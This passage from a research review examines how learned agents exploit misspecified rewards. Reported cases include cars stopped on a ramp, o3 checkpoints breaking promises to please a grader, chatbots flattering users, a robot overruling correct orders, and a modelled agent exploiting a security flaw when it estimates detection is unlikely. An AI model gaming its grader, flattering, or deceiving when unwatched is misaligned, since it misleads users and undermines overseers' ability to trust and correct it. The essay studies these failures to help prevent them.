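One of the transitions occurred on a simulated highway where the agent controlled cars joining from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes and used the average speed of all cars as the proxy. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. In an invented example, 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second and one more waits to join. If it merges, all 21 might slow to 27. If it stays stopped on the ramp, the average is (20 × 30 + 0)/21, or about 28.6. Stopping gives a higher proxy value, even though the stopped car never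 completes its commute.

The other cases were less absurd. In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions before many signs of infection were visible. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the proxy left out the political backlash against strict rules that seem unnecessary, which the true reward included. In insulin dosing, the larger network lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues considered a patient who has to watch costs, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. At those prices, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, and the larger network's treatment cost more than it saved.

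Network size measures exploration only indirectly, but two smaller tests are more direct. In Riverraid, longer training on one proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the epidemic simulation, Pan and colleagues tested more of the population, which gave the agent more accurate information but did not correct its objective. Its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly.

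Comparing the two rewards on ordinary behaviour would have given a designer little warning. The rewards were positively correlated in most of the environments, even for agents that had learned to exploit the difference between them. The correlation was negative only for the proxy that replaced commuting time with speed.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could find the bad policies without seeing the true reward. The detector measured how differently a policy would act from a trusted policy in the same situations. People had checked the trusted policy and found it acceptable. A detector's score was the probability that it would rank a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. For the speed proxy, two detectors that averaged the difference over time scored 53% and 55%, while one that used the range of the differences scored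 71%. That detector also did best on the epidemic, with 88%, but scored only 57% on a proxy that measured speed just near the merge, where the others reached 75%. These scores are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. This kind of detector also can't distinguish policies that are worse than the trusted one from policies that are better. Its information about the intended objective comes from the people who chose the trusted policy.

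Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, report that recent frontier language models still cheat at tasks to score well, with more sophisticated and varied methods than before. If developers penalize the cheating that a monitor detects, training may favour cheating that the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead let the detected cases change only a separate set of the model's parameters, which they remove after training. In small models, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect.

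### How training can favour attention to the grader

A language model can learn about the process that scores it, which gives it another possible objective. It may do a task well because its developers want that, or because it expects the grader to reward it. Both motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured how *reward-seeking* a model is, meaning how much its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. They didn't state these preferences in a prompt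 because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

Researchers took copies of a model saved at two stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
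|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents in both conditions dwell on honesty, which may have made the models more honest overall, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. The late model broke its promise in 87% of cases after training on documents describing its developers as preferring honesty. More exploration could hardly have helped, because the model already had the information about what its developers wanted and followed the grader anyway.

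Højmark and colleagues also used 14 coding evaluations about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotes. On average, the models again sided with the grader more as the run went on, though the increase varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed much less. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tasks raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

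Developers usually correct a wrong objective by making the training more varied. Højmark and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game but learned to run to the right instead. If the designers move the coin to a different place in each level, running right no longer earns the reward, which exposes the error. But a model that correctly works out what each grader wants gets a high reward in every environment, so varied training never penalizes it.

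More varied training may even encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided training is diverse enough.

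A simplified calculation with N training environments shows how this can happen. Each environment has its own trick that earns full reward there and is useless elsewhere, while reward-seeking earns full reward everywhere. In each environment, the model uses the available strategies in proportion to their weights. In basic policy-gradient training, a successful strategy's weight grows at a percentage rate proportional to how often the model uses it. So 1/weight falls at the same rate for all strategies that get the same amount of practice, and the first strategy whose 1/weight reaches zero takes over.

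A trick gets practice in only one environment out of N, so its 1/weight falls N times more slowly. If it starts with weight L and reward-seeking starts with weight G, the trick needs a time proportional to N/L and reward-seeking needs 1/G. Reward-seeking therefore wins if

N > L/G.

If the model is initially 1,000 times as likely to use the right trick as to think about the grader, reward-seeking takes over once there are more than 1,000 environments. Real tasks share many tricks, so it takes more environments than that.

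The evidence from trained models is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The rise in o3 may therefore depend on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning.

### The reward as evidence

An agent can treat its reward function as a clue to what its designer wants, rather than taking it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. The engineer expects grass and dirt paths, so the reward favours dirt over grass and doesn't mention lava. A robot that follows this reward literally may go straight across any lava it meets.

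Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot ask which true rewards would have led the engineer to write this one. They assume that the engineer chose a proxy that works well in the environment the engineer had in mind, with the probability

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in that environment, and β is larger for a more careful engineer. Bayes' rule then gives the robot a posterior over true rewards.

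Suppose that β = 1 and the engineer chooses between two proxies, one that sends the robot over dirt and one that sends it over grass. If the engineer dislikes grass, the grass route is worth 2 less than the dirt route, and the engineer picks the dirt proxy with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If the engineer likes grass, the grass route is worth 2 more, and the probability of picking the dirt proxy is 12%. A robot that starts out considering both cases equally likely and receives the dirt proxy becomes 88% sure that it should avoid grass.

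The robot learns nothing about lava, because the engineer's test environment had none and the proxy produces equally good behaviour there whether or not the engineer would mind lava. If the robot was 50% sure that the engineer would mind, it stays 50% sure. It should therefore trust the reward function about grass but not about lava, even though the function scores both. The agent with the rug could reason the same way if it knew that its designers had tested the sensor in a room without rugs.

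This uncertainty changes what the robot does. Suppose crossing the lava saves 4 units of time but does harm equivalent to 100 units if the engineer minds. If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineer minds, it expects a net loss of 46 units and goes around, whereas it would have crossed if it took the reward literally. It would cross only if it thought the chance of harm was below 4%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make their robot even more cautious by having it plan for unfavourable candidates for the true reward. In their simulations, this substantially outperformed taking the reward literally.

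However, a robot that cautiously drives around the lava remains uncertain about what the engineer wants. It might learn what lava does to its wheels by driving through, but it has to ask the engineer to find out how much the wheels matter.

A question is worth asking if the answer could change the robot's choice. Without an answer, the robot goes around the grass and gains nothing. With one, it crosses the grass half the time and saves 4, so a reliable answer is worth 2 on average. A robot that is certain of its reward would assign no value to the same answer. This value also differs from expected information gain, because a question about grass is informative but worth nothing if the robot can take a dirt path to the target anyway.

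Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. Their agent asks the designer to choose among several reward functions, and it picks the questions it expects to reveal the most about the true one. This is active learning applied to the objective, and it has the same weakness, because the agent uses the candidate reward functions it already has to judge which questions are informative.

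If an agent can't ask, it could trust its reward less where it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever the agent's own estimates differ from one another or its human raters disagree. In tests with simulated raters, this cut the exploitation of faulty rewards by up to 93.6%. The method relies on the assumption that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is greatest. The dirt sensor violates it by giving the same false reading every time, so as the agent tries the rug more often, its estimates converge and the discount shrinks.

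### Rewards the agent cannot see

The robot with the lava could always get an answer by accepting a penalty, but often an agent can't. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) describe such problems in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. In their setting, every action has a reward, but the agent sees it only through a monitor, which may be switched off, cover only some places or carry a penalty for use. The agent's task is to maximize the rewards whether or not it sees them.

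Suppose the owner of a household robot rates its work only when at home. While the house is empty, the robot can try a hundred ways to move the furniture. It will learn which are fast and which scratch the floor, but not whether the owner minds scratches. If it treats a missing rating as zero, it will also wrongly learn that scratching the floor is harmless when nobody is there.

The robot can correct this if the owner sometimes sees the same action. It can move a chair once in front of the owner and use that rating when the house is empty. To do this, the robot must assume that the owner's wishes don't depend on being home, which it can't confirm from the ratings. And if the owner never sees a certain room, every hypothesis about what the owner wants there fits the ratings equally well.

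An agent may also stop observing rewards too early if it is penalized for each observation, as in the problem studied in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020). In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent sees the reward each time it pulls an arm, so it keeps learning about that arm. In the paper's setting, it can keep pulling the arm without observing the reward and learn nothing. Its estimate of an action's value may therefore stay wrong even if it chooses the right action for other reasons.

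### Many values fit the same behaviour

Even if the agent can see everything a person does, it still has to infer what the person wants, and people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of two unknowns: a reward function, and a planner that turns the reward into actions and includes all of the person's biases.

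Someone who always chooses cake over fruit may like cake and choose well. A person who hates cake and reliably picks the worse option would make the same choices, as would someone who has no preference and follows a habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Even if the agent offers the person a thousand new menus, each of these explanations can be extended to predict every choice equally well.

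Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior isn't enough to find the right one, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as any explanation can be. For example, if a sensible planner and reward explain the data, then a planner that minimizes the negative of that reward explains the data too, and takes hardly any more words to describe.

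Asking questions doesn't avoid this, because an answer is also behaviour. Suppose the agent asks people whether they want something. The hypothesis that 90% of those who want it say yes and the hypothesis that 90% of those who *don't* want it say yes predict the same replies, but they lead to opposite conclusions about what a "yes" means. The agent has to assume something about how people's words and actions relate to their wishes. In everyday cases a mild assumption is enough, such as that people don't systematically do the reverse of what they want. But the agent can't learn this assumption from the data it needs the assumption to interpret. The household robot in the shower had a similar problem, because it couldn't tell from its readings which of them were false.

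### The true reward may not be a candidate

An agent that assumes the right things about people can still fail if the reward functions it considers leave out something they care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that infers what its owner wants and acts on that. The second robot can do better if the owner sometimes gives mistaken orders and the robot's model is right. If the model lacks a feature that matters to the owner, the robot may overrule correct orders.

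A delivery robot, for instance, can take a short route or one that is two minutes longer. Its owner always orders the longer one, because the short one passes a room where a baby sleeps. The robot's candidate rewards mention only time. They value a minute at w = 0.5 or w = 1, and the robot assumes that the owner orders the longer route by mistake with probability

1/(1 + e^(2w)),

which is 27% for the lower value and 12% for the higher one. After ten orders for the longer route, the robot favours the lower value by about 3,400 to 1. It still thinks that a saved minute is worth something, so it regards the eleventh order as another mistake and takes the short route.

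More orders make the robot more confident that w = 0.5 but never lead it to consider the baby. An obedient robot would have been right every time. Even under the better candidate, the probability of ten such orders in a row is only 2 in a million, so if the robot checked, it could notice that it had no good explanation for them.

A designer's mistaken beliefs can cause a related problem. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) imagine a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but confuses the switches. Any reward that the supervisor accepts will make the robot press the wrong one. They conclude that there may be no single true reward for the robot to find, and that this rules out inverse reward design. But the example depends on their attaching rewards to actions. The robot takes no action after it arrives, so the supervisor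 can reward only pressing a switch. A reward for arriving safely would be correct whichever switch leads there. Their own proposal is close to this, because their agent infers which states the person expects it to reach or avoid, and asks when it is unsure.

### An agent that avoids the answer

In the cases so far, a question could fail to help the agent but could not make it worse off, apart from the resources used to ask it. This changes when the agent learns its objective while pursuing it, because it may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that such an agent may avoid a question because it already knows what the answer would be.

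Their agent moves on a small grid and has two possible objectives, to become a banker or a doctor. It becomes a banker by collecting money one square north, which is worth 10 under the banker objective. It becomes a doctor by collecting a stethoscope one square south, which is worth 1 under the doctor objective. Each item is worth nothing under the other objective, and every move reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent can ask its father, one square west, or its mother, two squares east. The first answer it hears settles its objective. Until then, its learning rule gives each objective a probability of 1/2.

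Both parents would say "doctor", and the agent's world model already includes this. It has these options:

| What the agent does | Score it expects | Score under the correct objective |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the money without asking | ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Asks the father, then takes the stethoscope | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Takes the stethoscope without asking | ½ × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 |

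The agent takes the money, expecting a score of 4.9, but its true score is −0.1. Asking would lower its expected score by 4.2. Only 0.2 of that drop comes from walking. The other 4.0 comes from the answer, which would replace an objective that gives half its weight to the banker objective with one that is harder to satisfy.

An ordinary Bayesian learner couldn't do this. If it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it would already be certain of the doctor objective. In general, the average of its possible beliefs after a question, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is, equals its belief before the question, so it can't expect a question to move its beliefs in a particular direction. The agent on the grid can do this because its learning rule responds only to answers it has heard and ignores its knowledge of what they would be.

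Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy changes the objective it can expect to end up with. For a policy π, the expected objective is

Σ P(h | π) P(R | h) R,

where the sum runs over all histories h of actions and observations and all reward functions R. If every policy gives the same result, whatever has happened so far, the process is *unriggable*. On the grid, asking gives the doctor objective and not asking gives an equal mixture of the two, so the process is riggable.

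The same rule can make an agent ask pointless questions. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows and then collects the money. It scores 9.5, when going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the reward functions are suitably relabelled, any riggable process can lead an agent to choose one policy when another is certain to be better under every objective the agent considers.

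Even an unriggable process can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. The objective is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose to be rewarded for losing, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

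A stronger condition excludes this. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the objective and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, and the agent pursues the objective it would have learned by following that policy, regardless of what it actually does. The researchers compare this to telling an agent to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but doing so doesn't change its objective.

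On the grid, the default policy is to go to the mother. She would say "doctor", so the agent collects the stethoscope at once and earns 0.9. Exploration becomes useful again when the agent doesn't know what she would say, because it then has a good reason to ask her. In a version where each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the original agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects to earn 5.2 but earns only 2.45 by the mother's standard. The uninfluenceable agent walks farther to ask the mother and earns the 5.0 it expects.

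The remedy shifts much of the difficulty to the designers. They have to choose the default policy in advance, and if the mother is wrong about the child's career, the agent will act on her mistake. They also have to define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, which is easy in a grid world but hard elsewhere. The agent then needs a world model good enough to work out what would have happened under a policy it didn't follow, so the errors caused by missing data can return. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to correct an objective after seeing the results, for instance by giving or withholding approval, therefore have to accept that the agent may gain by influencing the correction.

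## Can training on human approval produce a self-confirming error?

Developers train most chatbots partly on human approval. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Many chatbots are *sycophantic*, which means that they agree with users or flatter them even when the users are wrong. The usual explanation is that people reward flattery. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe how a chatbot might also keep flattering people who would rather hear the truth, because it is wrong about what they approve of and its answers never lead to feedback that would correct the mistake.

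### One parameter for two kinds of answer

In their first model, an agent talks to users who are wrong about something. It can flatter a user by agreeing or be honest and correct the mistake, and the user then approves or disapproves. The agent tries to maximize approval. Its world model has a single parameter, θ. The agent assumes users approve of a flattering answer with probability θ and of an honest one with probability 1 − θ. So it can believe that users mostly approve of flattery or that they mostly approve of honesty, but not that they mostly approve of both.

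Under this world model, approval of flattery and disapproval of honesty both have probability θ, so they count as the same evidence. The best-fitting θ is simply the share of all answers that end in one of these two ways. If a share σ of the answers are flattering, and users really approve of flattery with probability f and of honesty with probability h, then

θ* = σf + (1 − σ)(1 − h).

This value minimizes the KL divergence from the truth. The agent prefers flattery when θ* is above 0.5.

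If users instead approve of 90% of honest answers and 60% of flattering ones, honesty is clearly better, and the formula becomes θ* = 0.1 + 0.5σ. An agent that always flatters then learns θ = 0.6. It correctly expects users to approve of 60% of its flattering answers, but it believes they would approve of only 40% of honest ones. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the agent gets 30 fewer approvals per 100 answers than it would by always being honest.

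The agent keeps flattering users as long as more than 80% of its answers are flattering. If it explores by giving honest answers 5% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers, 950 are flattering, of which users approve 570, and 50 are honest, of which users approve 45 and disapprove 5. The best-fitting θ is (570 + 5)/1,000, or 0.575, so the agent still estimates that users approve of only 42.5% of honest answers, although they approved 90% of the ones it gave. If it is honest 25% of the time, the best-fitting θ falls to 0.475 and the agent switches to honesty. Past answers also count, as they did for the agent with models V and G, so after 1,000 flattering answers, it takes about 250 honest ones before the agent switches.

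Once the agent is always honest, θ* drops to 0.1. The agent now correctly believes that users approve of 90% of honest answers, but it also believes that they approve of only 10% of flattering ones, when the true figure is 60%. Exploration has corrected its behaviour, but its world model is as wrong as before, because it now underestimates approval of flattery by 50 percentage points, as it once did approval of honesty. An agent that estimated the two approval rates separately would have learned both from a few dozen trials of each kind of answer.

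### Four regimes

What the agent ends up doing depends on whether each true approval rate is above or below one half.

| Users approve of | Agent with one parameter | Agent with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of honest answers, less than half of flattering ones | Honest | Honest |
| More than half of flattering answers, less than half of honest ones | Flatters | Flatters |
| More than half of both | Settles on either | Does whatever earns more approval |
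| Less than half of both | Keeps switching | Does whatever earns more approval |

In the last regime, the agent behaves like the seller who swung between two prices. Suppose users approve of 20% of flattering answers and 40% of honest ones. An agent that has only flattered concludes that honesty would get 80% approval, so it becomes honest. It then gets 40%, concludes that flattery would get 60%, and switches back. If it pools all its data, it ends up flattering a quarter of the time and gets 35% approval, less than the 40% it would get by always being honest.

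Xu and colleagues conclude that with an accurate model, honesty only has to earn more approval than flattery, but with the one-parameter model, flattery must also earn approval less than half the time. If users in the first example approved of 45% of flattering answers instead of 60%, an agent that always flattered would infer that honesty earned 55% and would switch to honesty without exploring.

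They apply the same mathematics to hallucination. The agent chooses between a fluent false answer and a more hesitant true one, and it treats fluency and accuracy as opposite ends of one scale.

The threshold of one half comes entirely from the assumption that the two approval rates add up to 100%. An agent that assumed a total of 150% would have been right in the first example and switched from flattery to honesty at once. The theorem therefore shows the consequences of one particular mistake, but not whether real chatbots make it.

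### When users really do prefer flattery

An accurate world model helps only if users prefer honesty. Xu and colleagues prove that when flattery earns more approval, an agent with an accurate model always flatters. Approval is then a misspecified proxy for what the designers want, and a better world model only makes the agent better at getting approval.

In this case the one-parameter agent may behave better than the accurate one. If users approve of 90% of flattering answers and 70% of honest ones, a one-parameter agent that has always been honest believes that users would approve of only 30% of flattering answers, so it stays honest. Exploration can end its honesty, because once flattery makes up more than a third of its answers, the agent learns that flattery wins more approval and keeps flattering.

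### When the range of possible beliefs decides

The second model in *Epistemic Traps* concerns deception. An agent has found a security flaw and can either report it or exploit it. Reporting always has a payoff of 10, while exploiting has a payoff of 100 if undetected and −100 if detected. If p is the probability of detection, the average payoff from exploiting is 100 − 200p, so reporting is better on average when p is above 0.45.

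The agent doesn't know p and considers only values within a fixed range. When it tries exploits, it learns the true value if that lies in the range, and otherwise settles on the nearest end. This gives three cases:

- **The whole range is below 0.45.** An agent that considers only values from 0 to 0.1 always chooses the exploit. If the true risk is 0.9, it expects to earn 80 each time and on average loses 80, but no number of failures can raise its estimate above 0.1.
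- **The whole range is above 0.45.** An agent that considers only values from 0.9 to 1 always reports the flaw. Even if somebody made it try a thousand exploits and all of them succeeded, it would still put the risk at 0.9.
- **The range includes 0.45.** An agent that considers values from 0.1 to 0.6 can learn from experience. If the true risk is 0.9, a run of exploits raises its estimate to 0.6 and it goes back to reporting. But reporting reveals nothing about the risk, so every value in the range then fits its data equally well.

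In the third case, a false belief can keep the agent's behaviour safe. Suppose the true risk of detection is 0.2 but the agent believes it is 0.6. It expects an exploit to lose 20 on average, so it reports the flaw and never finds out that it is wrong. If it explores, it learns that an exploit actually earns 60 on average and chooses the exploit from then on. The more accurate world model makes its conduct worse because its objective penalises deception only when it is detected.

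Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should limit what an agent can believe, so that no possible belief justifies an unsafe action. They call this *subjective model engineering* and say it keeps the agent safe whatever the true risk is. That holds for fixed payoffs, but the threshold of 0.45 moves when the payoffs change, so a limit on beliefs about risk protects only against payoffs of the size the designers anticipated. If an undetected exploit had a payoff of 2,000 instead of 100, even an agent that could never put the risk below 0.9 could expect a payoff of 110 from trying it.

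### The experiment on flattery

Xu and colleagues tested both accounts on six language models from 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the first experiment, a simulated user said something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between AGREE and CORRECT. A program then gave it a random "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1, with an approval rate (the probability of a 1) that the researchers had set for each action. The researchers prompted the model to maximize this score and showed it its last 10 choices with their results. They tested all 100 combinations of ten approval rates for AGREE and ten for CORRECT, ran each for 50 steps with 10 random seeds, and measured behaviour over the last 10 steps.

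The results broadly followed the four regimes. When only honesty had a high approval rate, the median rate of flattery was close to zero, and when only flattery did, the models flattered almost all the time. Results varied widely from run to run when both approval rates were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

However, learners without the one-parameter model would produce much the same pattern. For example, a learner that repeats an answer after approval and changes it after disapproval switches 80% of the time when users approve of 20% of either kind of answer, and 20% of the time when they approve of 80%. A learner that estimates the two approval rates separately can also get stuck on flattery if it starts there and never tries honesty. It gets stuck because it lacks data, and a single well-timed trial of honesty could be enough to change its behavior.

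A better test, which Xu and colleagues did not run, would show the language model a history for which the explanations predict different choices. For example, the history could contain nine flattering answers, six of which earned approval, and one honest answer that also earned it. The one-parameter agent would compute θ = 6/10 and flatter again, while an agent that averages approval separately for each type of answer would compare 67% with 100% and give an honest answer.

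The short history also differs from their theory, which describes an agent that learns from all its data. If people approve 60% of flattering answers and 90% of honest ones, ten flattering answers in a row earn four or fewer approvals about one time in six. A one-parameter agent that remembered only those ten would then switch to honesty. After ten honest answers, it would mistakenly switch back only about once in 7,000 times. Forgetting would therefore tend to free such an agent from its self-confirming error, as it helped the central bank escape high inflation.

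Other experiments suggest that the models' habits and the wording of the task matter too. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked versions of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to choose repeatedly between two planets, each of which yielded gold 25% of the time. With the least random sampling, the models changed planets after only 3% to 9% of their failures, and in at least 90% of runs they chose one planet at least 80% of the time. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, saw the most switching when both options rarely succeeded. The action names might explain the difference. If agreeing fails, correcting is the obvious alternative, but a failure on planet X gives no information about planet Y. That would fit the one-parameter account, though the two studies also used different prompts and mostly different models. The same tendency to stick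 with one option could explain why some runs kept choosing flattery when both approval rates were high.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much names affect a language model's choices. In one task, the model chose among three fields to get the best harvest. When the worst field was called "Productive Grassland" and the best "Arid Desert", OLMo 3.1 lost 97% of the maximum it could lose. It lost 47% when the names were random strings and 1% when they were accurate. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 15% in all three cases. "Agree", "correct" and "user satisfaction" also carry associations from ordinary language, so repeating the flattery experiment with neutral names would show how much its results depend on those associations.

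### Does a context window hold a posterior?

The language models' parameters stayed fixed in all of these runs, so the models adapted only to the text in their context. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Xu and colleagues treat the text as the agent's posterior, citing earlier work that interprets in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how well language models update on evidence this way. They compared the models' stated probabilities with the correct posterior in an invented world of proteins, and checked whether the probabilities were consistent with one another. The models generally violated Bayes' rule. Models that could reason at length did far better and computed some posteriors exactly. With code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. Whether the text acts as a posterior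 therefore depends on the model and on how it works through the problem. If an agent has seen 50 results, even a perfect reasoner would need more than the last 10 to compute its posterior.

The experiment shows how chatbots that developers have already trained on human preferences react to a short record of scores. Even a flawless Bayesian update in context would provide little evidence about training on approval, which changes a model's parameters over a very large number of answers to different questions and produces habits that carry over to new conversations.

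### The experiment on deception

The second experiment used the payoffs of 10, 100 and −100 and set the true detection risk to 11 values from 0 to 1. Each run again lasted 50 steps, with 10 seeds and a history of 10 results, and the researchers measured the last 20 steps. They tested each of the six language models under three system prompts, describing an optimistic, a pessimistic and an undecided agent.

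The optimistic agents chose the exploit nearly 100% of the time, even when detection was certain, while the pessimistic agents almost never chose it, even when detection was impossible. The undecided agents chose it less often as the risk rose, but often kept trying it at risks well above 0.45.

Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's range of possible beliefs determines its conduct, but they created the beliefs by instruction. In the optimistic prompt, they put the risk below 10% and wrote that the agent would "rarely update this belief, even after failures." A language model that only followed these instructions would produce the same flat line. In the pessimistic prompt, they also called safety the agent's highest priority, so they changed the objective as well as the belief. To separate the effect of belief from that of obedience, the researchers would have to instil the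 belief without telling the model to keep it, for example by training it on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders.

The undecided agents are the most interesting because their prompt told them to use the observed frequency of detection, kept between 0.10 and 0.60. The theory allows both actions to persist in this case, so it is compatible with almost any rate of exploits. The short history may also have affected the agents' choices, because after ten honest reports in a row, the prompt contains no record of a detected exploit and the agent has no evidence against trying again.

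### Sycophancy without a false belief

The one-parameter model may be correct for the comparisons that developers use in training. When people have to choose between a flattering answer and an honest one, the shares who choose each add up to 100%, as the agent assumes, so the self-confirming error does not arise. A chatbot trained on such choices can still become sycophantic, but that would be because people preferred flattery.

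Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out this more direct explanation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider training that maximizes reward while keeping the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. Ideally, this multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A higher β means that training gives more weight to reward and less to staying close to the earlier behaviour. Suppose a chatbot at first agrees with a false claim 20% of the time. If agreement earns 1 point more than correction, the chatbot will agree 40% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. If correction earns the extra point, it will agree 8% of the time at β = 1 and 3% at β = 2.

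Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. This effect can occur even when there is no mistake about what earns approval, so predicting approval more accurately would not remove it.

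How much people prefer flattery depends on whom researchers ask and about what. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. For each, it calculated the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and ties were the most common result in all three. For false claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

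Many of the preferred answers agreed with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a chatbot that agreement is generally rewarded. This is a more plausible way for a model of approval to be misspecified. Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and people prefer the agreeing answer in 90% of those cases but in only 30% of the others. People then prefer the agreeing answer in 78% of all comparisons. A learner that ignores whether the user is right will always agree, and more comparisons of the same kind will make it more confident that agreeing is best.

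Language models have the means to tell agreeing with a true claim apart from agreeing with a claim they could have recognised as false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal activity in the two cases. The patterns were almost identical in the early layers of the network and nearly unrelated by layer 25. Adding one of the patterns to the network's activity could make a model agree with false claims more often while barely changing how often it agreed with true ones. This is evidence against the idea that a model's structure forces it to confuse the two cases, though it doesn't show that the model predicts approval separately for each.

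Much of the sycophancy also appears before training on preferences begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests of sycophancy on successive training stages of three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. In all nine combinations of test and model, the score after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example answers are fixed in advance, so the model's behaviour during supervised fine-tuning doesn't affect which data it gets, and a self-confirming loop can't explain what it learns at that stage.

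Preference training for these models also used stored pairs of answers, so the study can't show how much a live loop of answers and approval would add. OLMo 3's largest late increase in siding with users' stated opinions, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came after a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Sycophancy can increase even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

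## Do current language-model agents look for evidence against their own beliefs?

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a language model could choose only between two fixed actions. Agents that operate software or do research can design their own tests, so researchers can observe whether the agents look for results that would prove them wrong.

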